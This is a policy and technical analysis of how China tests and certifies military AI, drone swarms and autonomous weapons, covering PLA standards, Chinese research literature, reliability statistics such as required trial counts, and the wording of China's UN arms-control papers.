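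The third stage uses activities that units already carry out. In *Research on the Design Method of Equipment in Service Assessment Subjects*, Zhou (2022), of the PLA's Army Academy of Armored Forces, proposes building the assessment into combat readiness, training, exercises and equipment management. Data collected this way cost little and come from ordinary soldiers instead of specialists. But a commander in an exercise wants to win it. If a drone's software seems doubtful at dusk, the commander will fly it at noon instead, and the assessors will get no data on how it performs at dusk.

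Both approvals assume that the product stays the same afterwards, and AI weakens that assumption. Armies protect it through configuration management, which means recording exactly which version of a product they have approved and controlling every later change. China's military standard for this practice, the CMC Equipment Development Department's *Configuration management* (2022), dates from the same year as the test regulations. It replaced a 2010 version and took effect on 1 September. For a drone with trained software, a useful record would have to include the software's parameters, and arguably the training data.

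*Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based*, an analysis from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes a rare report of an equipment trial, published in the military newspaper PLA Daily on 20 April 2026. A deputy brigade commander in the 82nd Group Army was testing uncrewed mine-clearing equipment on ground covered with barbed wire, trenches and tetrahedral obstacles. The manufacturer's technician had expected flat ground, and when the trial went badly, he took the officer aside and asked him to "ease up". According to the newspaper, the officer believes that lowering the standard so that equipment passes wastes money and may get soldiers killed in battle. The story also mentions people the PLA had disciplined for dining with factory staff and overlooking substandard equipment.

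PLA Daily published this as an example for others to follow, so it is poor evidence of how most officers behave. The faults it admits are more informative, since a military newspaper has little reason to invent them. The equipment had trouble communicating in complex terrain and coordinating with the crewed vehicles beside it. The disagreement over the test terrain also mattered, because the same equipment might have passed on a flat field.

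### Surveys of the Chinese literature

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese views on testing military AI comes from journals. For CSET, Sam Bresnick searched China's main database of academic articles for titles and abstracts that paired words such as "weapon" or "deterrence" with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". He read 130 relevant articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Of these, 20 were by authors from the PLA and its academies, 16 by engineers and researchers in the defence industry, and 12 by academics at other universities. The other 11 mostly gave no affiliation. More than three quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

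Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career in China. When an author recommended that China develop something, Bresnick therefore took this as evidence that the author thought it was lacking. This is a sensible way to read cautious writers, but it probably overstates the problems somewhat, because engineers everywhere recommend more research in their own field.

The articles are also weak evidence of how officials approve equipment, because many of the authors have no access to the PLA's newest systems, and those who do probably aren't free to describe them.

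Bresnick's sample ends in December 2022, and AI has changed a lot since then. For a later study, CSET examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. Its *China is using the private sector to advance military AI* reports that China's established defence companies still led this market. Contracts are better evidence of what the PLA is buying than articles are, but they reveal little about how it decides whether a purchase works.

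More detail about military testing is public outside China. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) extracted 240 separate test practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. It counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. Nothing in the Xinhua notice of the 2022 regulations would meet that standard.

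### What Chinese authors say AI changes

Writers in Bresnick's survey generally agree that people will not trust intelligent weapons without testing. Two of them, Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang, wrote about arms control for LAWS and argued that nobody can fully evaluate an autonomous weapon because nobody can test it in every possible scenario.

A simple calculation supports their argument. Suppose only six factors affect a drone's recognition software: light, weather, height, terrain, camouflage and vehicle type. If each can take ten values, there are a million combinations. At ten flights a day, a team would need about 274 years to test each one once.

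Gunners test an artillery shell by firing it at a few angles and calculating the rest, because its path changes smoothly with the angle. Recognition software, by contrast, can be right at 900 metres and at 1,100 metres but wrong at 1,000, or change its answer because of a pattern painted on a roof. The difficulty of predicting how it will perform in untested situations is therefore a larger part of the problem Niu and Wang describe than the number of situations. They also warn that trials can be dangerous, which limits how many of the hardest situations anyone will attempt.

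Testers could infer more if they knew why the software decides as it does. A drone that recognises a tank by the shape of its turret will probably recognise it in snow, but one that has learned to look for muddy tracks will not. Chinese authors often complain about this opacity, and several call machine learning a "black box". CSET's table of their concerns gives selected examples, not a count, with eight under explainability, three under reliability and two under controllability. China's diplomats ask for reliability and controllability, and the opacity that engineers complain about helps explain why both are hard to demonstrate.

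Two other authors, Xue Ying and Fang Chao, wrote that a system's intelligence is difficult to measure. They argued that people will not trust a system if they cannot easily verify how intelligent it is.

#### Scarce data

China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and authors in the survey worry that it lacks combat data for training intelligent weapons. Some add that exercise data are a poor substitute because exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that people still record some military data on paper and seldom digitise them. Others say that even real combat data would be hard to label correctly because of the confusion and deception of battle. If nobody knows whether the burning vehicle in a picture was a tank or a decoy, a tester can't use the picture to check whether the software identified it correctly.

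Proposed remedies include simulated data, partnerships with commercial firms and learning methods that need only a few examples. These learning methods help developers more than testers. With them, software may learn to recognise a new tank from 20 pictures instead of 20,000, but testers need as many fresh pictures as before to measure how often it errs. They can't reuse the 20, because the software was trained on them.

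Simulation can provide more test material. Zhong Yue and two co-authors at PLA Unit 63966 divide a test into subsystems and build digital models of the equipment, terrain and environment (Zhong, Zhang and Wu, *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, *National Defense Technology*, 2024). They then repeat a cycle of modelling, testing and verification to make the models more credible. They used this method to build a testing platform for one unnamed piece of equipment, and report that digital testing is quicker, cheaper, more compatible and easier to operate than trials with real hardware.

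The accuracy of a simulation depends on engineers repeatedly comparing the model with real trials and correcting it, not on these four advantages. This gives the simulated results some support from the real ones, but only for conditions that somebody has tried in reality. Software that uses cameras has a further problem. If developers train it in a simulator and testers examine it in the same simulator, it may do well by exploiting something that exists only there, such as shadows that are too sharp.

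Tang (2024), of PLA Unit 32200 in Jinzhou, writes in *Reflection on the digital transformation needs of equipment testing and appraisal* that current test and appraisal work cannot meet the needs of the new system. The paper is about how equipment withstands its environment, not about AI, but tests of AI would have to build on this kind of testing.

#### An enemy who cheats

In war, unlike in ordinary engineering, an opponent is looking for inputs that make the software fail. Authors in CSET's survey mention adversarial samples (inputs an opponent designs to make a machine-learning model err) and the contamination of training data before a weapon is finished. In the journal *Helicopter Technique*, Chen Weijun, Zou Qing and Tu Weijun (2021) worried about camouflage and false targets that deceive electro-optical sensors. They also noted how hard it is to tell military from civilian ships in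 crowded waters.

A high average score in tests does not show that a drone will work against an enemy who tries to deceive it. A drone may be right on 99 of 100 ordinary scenes, but if the enemy discovers that a certain pattern of netting hides tanks from it, he will cover every tank with that netting, and the drone's accuracy in battle may be close to zero. Testers therefore need a team that attacks the software as an enemy would, and that has enough time and knowledge of the system to do it well. Even then, the team may find no weakness partly because it did not look hard enough.

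Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou, who wrote on how to evaluate the jamming resistance of a missile's seeker (the part that finds the target), called for standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles. Shared datasets would let the PLA compare different companies' products fairly. They would have to stay secret and change regularly, since a company that knows the test can train for it.

#### Missing standards

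Xu Chenhua, who proposed a framework of standards for intelligent weapons, thought their standardisation was at an early stage. Guo Yongjin and Ju Hongbin complained that developers of uncrewed maritime equipment were working in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Without a shared standard, each manufacturer can choose its own measure of success. One company may claim 95 per cent accuracy based only on clear pictures, while another bases the same claim on all pictures.

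Several authors want standards for testing drone swarms, human-machine teams and intelligent weapons in general. Others want every supplier to test its own product before it is connected to the other parts, because a swarm depends on radios, sensors and data processing, which can each fail differently.

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, has since issued two standards on how uncrewed systems sense, decide and act together. Both were issued and took effect on 29 September 2025. *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025) covers verification testing and sets out an overall test process. The other covers evaluating effectiveness. In China, standards from such societies are voluntary, whereas the configuration-management standard is an official military one. The CICC standards give engineers a common procedure,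 but the PLA need not use it when it approves a weapon.

### Scoring a ground-attack drone

Many Chinese proposals take the form of an index system, with a list of indicators, a weight for each and a rule for combining them into one grade. For example, *Combination weighting based cloud model evaluation of autonomous capability of ground-attack UAV*, an article in the journal of Beihang University in Beijing, rates how autonomous a ground-attack drone is on five aspects: perception and detection, planning and decision-making, combat execution, safety management, and learning and evolution.

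The weights come from two sources. In one, the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare the indicators in pairs and state how much more important one is than the other. The other, the entropy method, ignores opinion and gives more weight to indicators on which the drones differ. In its standard form, let *x_ij* be the score of drone *i* on indicator *j*, with *m* drones in all. Then

p_ij = x_ij / Σ_i x_ij,

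e_j = −(1 / ln m) Σ_i p_ij ln p_ij,

w_j = (1 − e_j) / Σ_k (1 − e_k).

When all drones score the same on indicator *j*, *e_j* is 1 and the weight *w_j* is zero. The article uses improved versions of both methods and combines their weights with a procedure from game theory designed to find a compromise between the two sets.

Finally, the article expresses each grade as a "cloud" rather than a single number such as 0.8. A cloud has a central value, a spread around it and a measure of how uncertain that spread is. This is a reasonable way to treat judgements on which experts differ, such as "good" or "fairly good". In a simulated comparison, the method gave three drones clearly different levels of autonomy.

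If three drones all manage safety equally badly, the entropy method's standard formula gives safety no weight, because the safety scores do not help to tell the drones apart. The experts' weights correct this only as far as the compromise allows. This may be acceptable for choosing between drones, but it does not establish whether any of them is safe enough to enter service.

Averages can also hide a serious fault. Suppose the five weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, in the order above. A drone that scores 0.2 on safety and 0.9 on everything else gets a total of 0.795, which ranks it above a drone that scores 0.75 on everything. Testers can prevent this by setting a minimum for safety that every drone must meet, whatever its other scores. "Human suspension at any time" would have to be such a minimum, because better cameras can't make up for its absence.

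The fifth aspect, learning and evolution (学习进化), contrasts most strikingly with China's diplomatic papers. The papers China submitted in Geneva list the ability to evolve by learning as one of five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, while this index treats it as a capability and rates a drone that has more of it as more autonomous. The two positions can be reconciled, because China objects only to evolution beyond human expectations, and a high autonomy score does not imply approval. However, the index rates how much a drone can learn without considering whether people expected what it learned.

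The three-drone comparison is also weak support for the method. It shows that the method gives different drones different scores. Showing that the scores are right would require comparing them with the drones' performance in trials.

### Testing a swarm

A swarm of drones that coordinate among themselves is harder to evaluate than a single drone. *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* (2020), by Liang, Hou and colleagues at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, argues that swarms go far beyond what traditional test and evaluation covers. It cites their autonomous coordination, intelligent confrontation with an opponent, and emergence, which means that the group does something no single member does alone. For example, if each drone follows a harmless rule to join its neighbours when they find a target, 50 drones may attack one truck and leave the rest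 of the column untouched. Testing the drones one at a time would not reveal this.

Four years later, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* that swarm testing still suffered from unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated methods. They catalogued the indicators in earlier studies and divided them into basic and composite groups, each with its own evaluation methods. The time taken to first detect a target would be a basic indicator, for example, and "coordination capability" a composite one built from several measurements. For practical experience, they drew partly on American projects, including the Perdix micro-drones and a programme on drones that cooperate when an enemy blocks their communications.

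Because of publishing delays, the literature is older than its publication dates suggest. The journal received the review by Zhao and colleagues in March 2022 and published it 22 months later. Drones and their control software changed a good deal in that time.

A full trial of a swarm is expensive, so planners need to choose carefully which trials to run. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *基于任务可靠性的无人集群作战试验方案设计*. Three of the four authors are at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, the PLA's main technical university, and the fourth is at an institute for tracking and communications in Beijing. They model mission reliability, roughly the chance that the swarm completes its task, for three kinds of mission: reconnaissance, strike, and the two combined. They then use an algorithm to search for test plans that combine high reliability with low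 cost.

Since the two aims conflict, the algorithm first produces a set of plans called a Pareto frontier. A plan is on the frontier if no other plan is better on one aim without being worse on the other. Suppose plan A completes its mission with probability 0.80 for 1 million yuan, plan B with 0.95 for 1.5 million, and plan C with 0.90 for 1.6 million. Plan C is not on the frontier because B is cheaper and more reliable. A and B are, and the planner has to decide whether raising the probability of success by 0.15 is worth another half a million yuan. The article then selects the best plan from the frontier, considering both aims.

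Wang and colleagues want the test to succeed, which is sensible when a failed trial can waste months of preparation. But testers may learn little about when the swarm fails from a trial it is very likely to complete. The mine-clearing officer passed over the flat ground because he wanted more than a successful trial. A test programme needs some missions near the limit of what the swarm can do, and a planner using this method would have to set the difficulty of those missions before the algorithm minimises the cost.

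Other engineers are working on how to derive test indicators. Peng, Ni and colleagues (2025) address this problem for intelligent equipment in *Construction of Intelligent Equipment Capability Evaluation System*, published in a journal on uncrewed undersea systems. In *Construction method of equipment operational test indicator system based on UAF*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025) start from the Unified Architecture Framework, an international scheme for describing large systems in linked diagrams. Their first diagram shows the mission and its participants, and the next shows the requirements, capabilities and activities the mission calls for. They derive the test indicators from these models, so a tester should be able to trace each measurement back to a purpose.

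This method improves on a list drawn up by experts because nobody can quietly drop an inconvenient indicator without also changing the requirement behind it. But the indicators depend on what goes into the first diagrams. If the mission is to destroy vehicles on a road, the method yields indicators for finding and hitting vehicles. It yields indicators for buses spared, or for how quickly the swarm obeys an order to stop, only if someone writes those into the requirements at the start.

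## Reliability: the papers' word and the engineers' measure

Testers can measure whether a weapon is "reliable" only after someone has defined the word. China has asked for reliable AI in five texts at the UN since December 2021. Three are papers for the CCW, and one is the October 2025 statement to a General Assembly committee. The fifth is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025), which China submitted in April 2025 under a General Assembly resolution on military AI.

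| Date | Text | Wording | What should be reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Position paper on military AI | "security, reliability and manageability" | AI technologies |
| July 2022 | Working paper on LAWS | "secure, reliable, manageable" | Weapons systems |
| July 2022 | Same paper, on acceptable weapons | "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" | The way people can use them |
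| November 2022 | Ethics paper | "safe, reliable, controllable" | AI in general |
| April 2025 | Submission to the UN | "secure, reliable, and controllable"; "safety, reliability, and controllability" | AI technologies |
| October 2025 | Statement to the committee | "safe, reliable and controllable" | The use of AI |

China's CCW paper of November 2025 does not use the word "reliability". Neither does Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), a summary of a speech in which the ambassador asked that weapons remain under human control at all times. A summary can leave words out, so the word's absence there is weak evidence of any change.

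In its 2021 paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries to improve the reliability of AI and to build their capacity for "the assessment, management and control of AI security". The paper does not connect assessment with reliability, so on a strict reading, a country could meet both requests without assessing whether a weapon is reliable.

### The Chinese words behind the English

These phrases translate four Chinese adjectives: 安全 (*anquan*, "safe" or "secure"), 可靠 (*kekao*, "reliable"), 可控 (*kekong*, "controllable") and 可信 (*kexin*, "trustworthy" or "credible"). Only 可靠 has a stable English translation.

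The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security. In the English version of its April 2025 submission, the ministry writes in the opening paragraph that it wants AI to be "secure" and near the end that it wants to enhance AI's "safety". The Chinese version, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, uses 安全 in both places. Engineers who work in English distinguish the two. A drone that falls on a village because its battery fails is unsafe, and a drone that obeys an enemy who imitates its operator is insecure. Testers would look for these faults in different ways. An English reader who sees "security" in the 2021 paper thinks of attackers, but the Chinese word also covers accidents.

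PLA engineers have a narrower definition of 安全性. The military's 2005 standard on reliability terms, *可靠性维修性保障性术语*, translates the term as "safety" and defines it as a product's ability not to cause casualties, destruction of the system, major property loss, or danger to health and the environment. A newer edition came out in 2021.

The change from "manageability" in 2021 to "controllable" in later texts was probably only a change in translation. When Li Song presented the 2021 paper in Geneva, he spoke of 安全性、可靠性、可控性, according to a Chinese state television report. The April 2025 submission uses the same three nouns, and its English version translates the last as "controllability".

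"Credible" is harder to trace because the UN issued the July 2022 paper in English only. The original was most likely 可信. Ten months earlier, a government-appointed committee on AI governance had made 确保可控可信, "ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy", one of six basic requirements in its ethical norms for AI, *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021). PLA engineers had also used 可信性 as their term for dependability until the 2005 standard renamed it. They meant the ability of equipment that is in working order at the start of a mission to do its job at any random moment during it, expressed as a probability. The everyday meaning, that people have grounds to trust the thing, is more probable here because the diplomats were writing about AI soon after the civilian norms came out.

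### A formula from civilian policy

The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" dates back to at least June 2019, when the same committee issued the Chinese central government's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. In the Chinese text, the committee says the principles are meant to better coordinate development and governance and to ensure that AI is 安全可靠可控. In December 2021, Li Song explained the purpose of the military paper in almost the same words: to coordinate the relationship between development and governance, and to ensure that the development of AI is 安全、可靠、可控.

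So much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't prove that the diplomats consulted the 2019 document. Officials may have been repeating a stock phrase. The announcement of the 2019 principles puts the three words in a different order, with "controllable" before "reliable". China used the formula again in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), adding fairness as a fourth quality.

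The 2019 principles are for everyone involved in developing AI, including makers of hospital software and delivery robots. None of the wording comes from the PLA's definitions, so a Chinese diplomat who says "reliable" may not mean what a Chinese test engineer means by it.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Someone who calls a reconnaissance or attack drone reliable could mean any of these:

- It seldom breaks. The engine, radio and computer keep working for the whole flight.
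- It classifies correctly. It recognises a tank as a tank and a bus as a bus.
- It behaves predictably. People who know the drone can foresee what it will do in a given situation.
- It resists attack. It does the other three while an enemy jams it, deceives it or tampers with its data.

A drone can have one of these qualities without the others. A drone that never breaks down but mistakes every bus for a tank is mechanically sound, and its errors are predictable. One that classifies targets correctly 96 times in 100 is accurate, but it is hard to predict if nobody can tell in advance which four it will get wrong. Either drone may also be fooled by a painted decoy.

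The 2005 standard defines reliability as a product's ability to perform its specified function under specified conditions and within a specified time. NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and their systems, uses nearly the same three elements but defines reliability as a probability. Chinese engineers have a separate word for that probability, 可靠度, but the diplomats always use 可靠性, which means the quality of being reliable.

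Recognition fits better under another term in the standard, "capability" (固有能力), which the standard illustrates with lethality, maximum speed, accuracy and range. Resistance to attack comes closest to "survivability", the ability to avoid or withstand a hostile environment and finish the mission without destructive damage or casualties. A drone tricked into attacking a decoy suffers no damage, so this definition may not cover deception.

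The standard also has a term for the whole, "system effectiveness", which depends on availability, dependability and capability. In the simplest model one multiplies them. Suppose a drone is ready to fly with probability 0.95, keeps working through the flight with probability 0.95, and then identifies its target correctly with probability 0.80. The result is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.722.

Perfect engines and radios would raise this only to 0.80.

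In 2021 the ministry called for reliable "AI technologies" in a paragraph on technological security. This context suggests that "reliable" applies to software more than engines, and so perhaps means correct classification, but the paragraph gives no further detail.

The July 2022 paper is about whole weapons systems, so "reliable" can naturally be read there as "seldom breaks". China lists compliance with IHL, which includes the duty of distinction, as a separate requirement. That requirement would cover correct classification, so "reliable" need not. The paper also comes closest of the papers to addressing resistance to attack. In it, China asks countries to consider "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" and the "complex and open environment" when they choose measures to reduce risk, but does not require that a weapon be shown to be reliable under those conditions.

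In the ethics paper, China asks for reliability in the design, implementation and application of algorithms, and later in the same sentence for AI that is "predictable". China evidently did not think that one word included the other, and delegations in Geneva have since argued about the distinction. The ethics paper is the only one of the five texts in which China asks for predictability, and it concerns AI in general.

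The two texts from 2025 do not support any particular meaning of "reliable". In April the ministry said countries should make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable through laws and regulations, ethical guidelines, education and training. Trained operators do make fewer mistakes, but a country could adopt all of these measures without testing a single system.

### How many trials a number needs

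None of the passages contains a threshold, a test condition or a confidence level. The calculation that gave 299 faultless trials for a weapon that learns works for any threshold and confidence level.

Let *R* be the reliability that testers want to show, meaning the probability that a single trial succeeds. A weapon whose true reliability is no better than *R* will succeed in *n* independent trials in a row with a probability of at most R^n. The testers want such a weapon to slip through only rarely, with a probability of at most 1 − C, where *C* is the confidence level. So they need

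R^n ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Rounded up to whole trials, the results are:

| Reliability to show | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

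Raising the confidence level takes fairly few extra trials, but raising the reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent requires ten times as many trials. To show 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, testers have to plan for 299 trials if they allow no failures and 473 if they allow one.

A confidence level of 95 per cent means that a weapon below the threshold would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a weapon that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. The test can also reject good weapons. A drone with a true reliability of 99.5 per cent fails half as often as the threshold allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

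Diplomatic texts can include such figures. The CCW's amended protocol on mines, which states agreed in 1996 and China has joined, requires that no more than 10 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in a thousand still function as mines after 120 days. By the formula above, a state would have to test 2,995 mines, and find none still working as mines after 120 days, to show the second figure with 95 per cent confidence. The protocol sets no confidence level either, so a state could declare a much smaller sample sufficient.

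Setting a reliability figure is much easier for a mine that should switch itself off than for a drone that should avoid hitting buses. A treaty that tolerated a 1 per cent error rate might also seem to permit hitting one bus in a hundred. These are good reasons for diplomats to avoid a common figure, but weaker reasons for not asking each state to set its own.

### The PLA's own reliability test

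Chinese military engineers have to state such numbers for ordinary equipment. The relevant standard is the PLA General Armaments Department's *Reliability testing for qualification and production acceptance* (2009), known as GJB 899A. It covers equipment on the ground, on ships and in aircraft, as well as air-launched weapons, and parts of it were modified to follow an American military handbook.

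The standard's measure is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the total test time divided by the number of failures that count against the product. Its test plans are for failures that follow an exponential distribution, in which a product that has already run for 50 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. If θ is the MTBF, the reliability over a time *t* is

R(t) = e^(−t/θ).

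A drone with an MTBF of 20 hours therefore has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a two-hour flight.

Before the test, the buyer and the producer agree on a lower MTBF, the worst the buyer will accept, and an upper MTBF, which a good product should reach. They also agree on the consumer's risk, which is the chance that the test passes a product below the lower value, and the producer's risk, which is the chance that it fails a product at or above the upper value. Li Gencheng and Jiang Tongmin, engineers at Beihang University, explain in *Selection of Parameters in Fixed-Duration Reliability Qualification Test Scheme* that makers suffer when a good product fails and users suffer when a bad one passes.

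Suppose the lower value for a drone's radio is 100 hours and the upper value 300. If the buyer insists on a consumer's risk of 5 per cent and allows no failures, the test has to last *T* hours, where

e^(−T/100) ≤ 0.05,

which gives *T* = 300. This is the earlier formula again, with hours in place of trials. But a good radio, with a true MTBF of 300 hours, would pass such a test only 37 per cent of the time, and no manufacturer would be happy with that. A longer test that tolerates some failures is fairer. With 930 hours and up to five failures allowed, a bad radio passes about 10 per cent of the time and a good one fails about 9 per cent of the time.

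GJB 899A also calls for the test to be run by an accredited laboratory independent of the contractor or, as a second choice, by the contractor's own laboratory under supervision. The buyer must approve the choice. The test programme generally states the statistical plan, the risks, the environmental conditions and what counts as a failure. China's position papers leave out all of these details for autonomous weapons, though the PLA expects its engineers to write them down for a radio.

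However, the same test would not be enough for a drone's recognition software. The standard's environmental conditions are electrical stress, vibration, temperature and humidity, and a drone can spend 300 hours on a shaking table in a climate chamber without having to recognise anything. Testers could add wrong identifications to the failure criteria, but they would then have to design a range of test scenes, which the standard's conditions do not cover.

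The statistics also fit military AI poorly. The PLA's terminology standard separates random failures, which happen by chance, from systematic ones, which have a fixed cause and go away only when someone changes the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedure or another related factor. A radio part that burns out is usually a random failure. A drone that mistakes a certain kind of bus for a tank because of its training has a systematic fault, and may repeat the mistake whenever it sees one. The average number of hours between its mistakes then mostly reflects how often it encounters that kind of bus.

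Testing 20 radios shows how much they vary, because no two are quite alike. But 20 drones with the same software and parameters have the same blind spots, so flying all of them past one bus is closer to one trial than to 20.

### Independent trials and a deceiving enemy

The figure of 299 trials holds only if the trials are independent, meaning that one result does not make the same result more likely in the next. The trials must also take place under conditions like those in which soldiers will use the weapon.

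Independence is easy to lose. Suppose a team makes ten flights and the drone passes 30 vehicles on each, for a total of 300 encounters with no mistakes. That appears to be enough for 99 per cent reliability. But all the vehicles on one flight share the same light, weather and road. If the results within a flight have a correlation ρ, and each flight has *m* encounters, statisticians reduce the sample to an effective size of about

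n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the 300 encounters provide about as much information as 300 / 15.5, or 19, independent ones. Nineteen successes in a row support a reliability of only about 85 per cent at the same confidence level. The team would learn more from 100 flights past three vehicles each, but those would cost much more, which is presumably why people are tempted to count vehicles instead of flights.

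Testers can correct for differences in ordinary conditions between the test range and the battlefield if they know what those differences are. For example, if it rains on a tenth of test days but on half the days in the war zone, they can give the rainy flights more weight. Testers cannot correct for deception this way, because an enemy chooses whatever conditions the drone handles badly.

Let *q* be the share of encounters in which the enemy uses a trick that works, R₀ the drone's success rate without the trick and R₁ its success rate with it. Its success rate in battle is

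R = (1 − q)R₀ + qR₁.

On the test range, *q*, the share of encounters in which the enemy uses the trick, may be zero, so the test measures R₀, the drone's success rate without the trick. Suppose R₀ is 0.99 and R₁, the success rate against the trick, is 0.10. If the enemy manages to use the trick in four encounters out of five, the success rate in battle is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.10, or about 0.28. More trials on the same range would only make the estimate of R₀ more precise. The enemy chooses *q*, and may not choose it until after the drone has entered service.

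Testers cannot honestly give a single reliability figure for "combat", but they can report R₁ separately for each trick they have tried, with the number of trials and the confidence level for each. The commander can then look at the worst figure instead of the average.

### What Chinese engineers measure

Chinese engineers have written a good deal about how to get more confidence from fewer trials, mostly for conventional equipment. Their methods are relevant because expensive weapons with learning software will also be limited to too few trials.

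Engineers have also long distinguished between whether a weapon works and whether it hits its target. In *基于飞行可靠度的海防战术导弹抽样检验方案* (2011), Shi Jiqing and Wang Shuning of Tsinghua University examined how inspectors sampled batches of coastal-defence missiles. The main measure was the probability of hitting the target, which they argued was the wrong way to check whether production quality stayed consistent. They proposed flight reliability instead, and in their simulation the new plan needed fewer missiles. Testers would want both figures for a weapon with recognition software, because a drone with no manufacturing faults can still run software that picks the wrong targets.

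Another approach is to use evidence from development. Yin, Shang and colleagues (2016), of the Ordnance Engineering College in Shijiazhuang, did this in *装备测试性增长过程的贝叶斯验证方法* to check how well equipment detects and locates its own faults. Existing test plans needed many sample faults, took a long time and gave low confidence. The team modelled how the equipment had improved during development, used the model to form a prior estimate, and updated that estimate with field results by Bayes' rule. In their worked example, this raised confidence with relatively few samples and lowered the risk to both buyer and producer.

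If testers count earlier work on a drone as 200 faultless trials, they need only 99 new ones to reach 299. The result is then only as reliable as their reasons for counting that work. If the 200 trials took place in a simulator, or with an older set of parameters, the testers may be counting results from a different program.

Hu Lin and Wu Hecheng work on a related problem, how to predict the reliability of a product that engineers are still repairing and improving. Hu and Wu (2025), in *基于AMSAA模型的航天产品可靠性增长预测研究*, use a model named after a US Army analysis agency. In its standard form, the expected number of failures up to time *t* is

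N(t) = λt^β,

and the product is improving if β is less than 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, for instance, engineers see five failures in the first 100 hours and only five more in the next 300. The current MTBF, which is 1 divided by the slope of N(t), rises from 40 hours to 80.

Hu and Wu add a factor that converts hours under test stress into hours in the real environment. They then calculate a lower limit for the mean time between failures (MTBF) of an aerospace product at ten confidence levels from 0.90 to 0.99, and report better results than earlier methods at every level. This kind of figure could support the word "reliable" because it gives a number of hours that the product's MTBF exceeds, with a stated confidence.

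Neither step is easy to apply to software that learns. The growth model suits a product that gets better as engineers remove its faults, but retraining software to recognise one vehicle can make it worse at recognising another. And nobody has a factor for converting hours of flying over a quiet road into hours above an enemy who has studied the drone and is trying to deceive it.

A newer Chinese school of thought starts from the user's requirements instead of the failure count. CICC, the professional society behind the standards for uncrewed systems, has also issued a terminology standard for what it calls "belief reliability", *确信可靠性术语* (2025), with Beihang University among the drafters. One of its first terms is the "performance threshold of requirements", the limit the user sets for the system's performance. For a drone, that might be a maximum rate of attacks on civilian vehicles. The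 standard is not specific to AI, but a tester of AI would also have to start from the user's requirements.

Work on equipment that uses machine learning is at an earlier stage. In *多无人系统协同中的人工智能安全探索*, Shi Wen, Wang Kaiwen and colleagues (2021) wrote that the technology for groups of uncrewed systems had reached an unprecedented level, while research on the safety of their AI was still in its infancy. They recommended a national platform for verifying uncrewed systems. The technology has advanced a great deal since then, but in January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that testing and assessing the safety of AI was becoming more difficult, and that defences were still at an exploratory stage. Its report covers civilian industry, where testers don't have to keep their test data secret from a foreign army.

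These two works diagnose problems and make recommendations. The confidence limits come from the papers on conventional products. It is hard to find public Chinese test results that give the reliability of a learning-enabled weapon with the number of trials and a confidence level. The PLA may well have such results, but it would have obvious reasons not to publish them.

### "Premature use"

A test gate is a point in a development programme that a product may not pass until it has met a stated condition. GJB 899A provides one for conventional equipment, because every test under it ends in a decision to accept or reject. China's CCW papers come closest to a gate in the 2021 position paper, where the ministry says countries need to "avoid the premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences".

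"Premature" implies that use will eventually stop being premature, so something must change first, and somebody must be able to tell that it has. A test result is the obvious evidence. The clause also says that a country should not use the technology until then, whereas calls for reliability alone state no such consequence.

But the ministry doesn't say what has to change. A general could argue that a drone is ready because it has passed 299 trials, because lawyers have approved it, or because a rival has already deployed something similar. The ministry doesn't say who decides either, and in practice it will be the government that wants the weapon. The clause also uses "avoid", which is weaker than "prohibit", and it covers only technologies that "may cause serious consequences", so somebody has to assess the risk before it applies.

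The clause appears beside a call for "tiered and categorized regulation", which would make sense if systems had to pass a test before being deployed. A country could require 59 trials without a failure for a drone that only takes pictures and 2,995 for one that attacks on its own. However, the paper doesn't define any tiers, and China has left each country to decide on its own measures.

China repeated the clause on premature use in its November 2022 ethics paper, but this time called on governments to require research and development organisations to avoid such use. The paper's request for evaluation before use is in a separate paragraph. Together, the two requests would come close to a rule that nobody should use a risky system until it has been evaluated, but China did not combine them. The July 2022 paper on autonomous weapons does not contain the clause.

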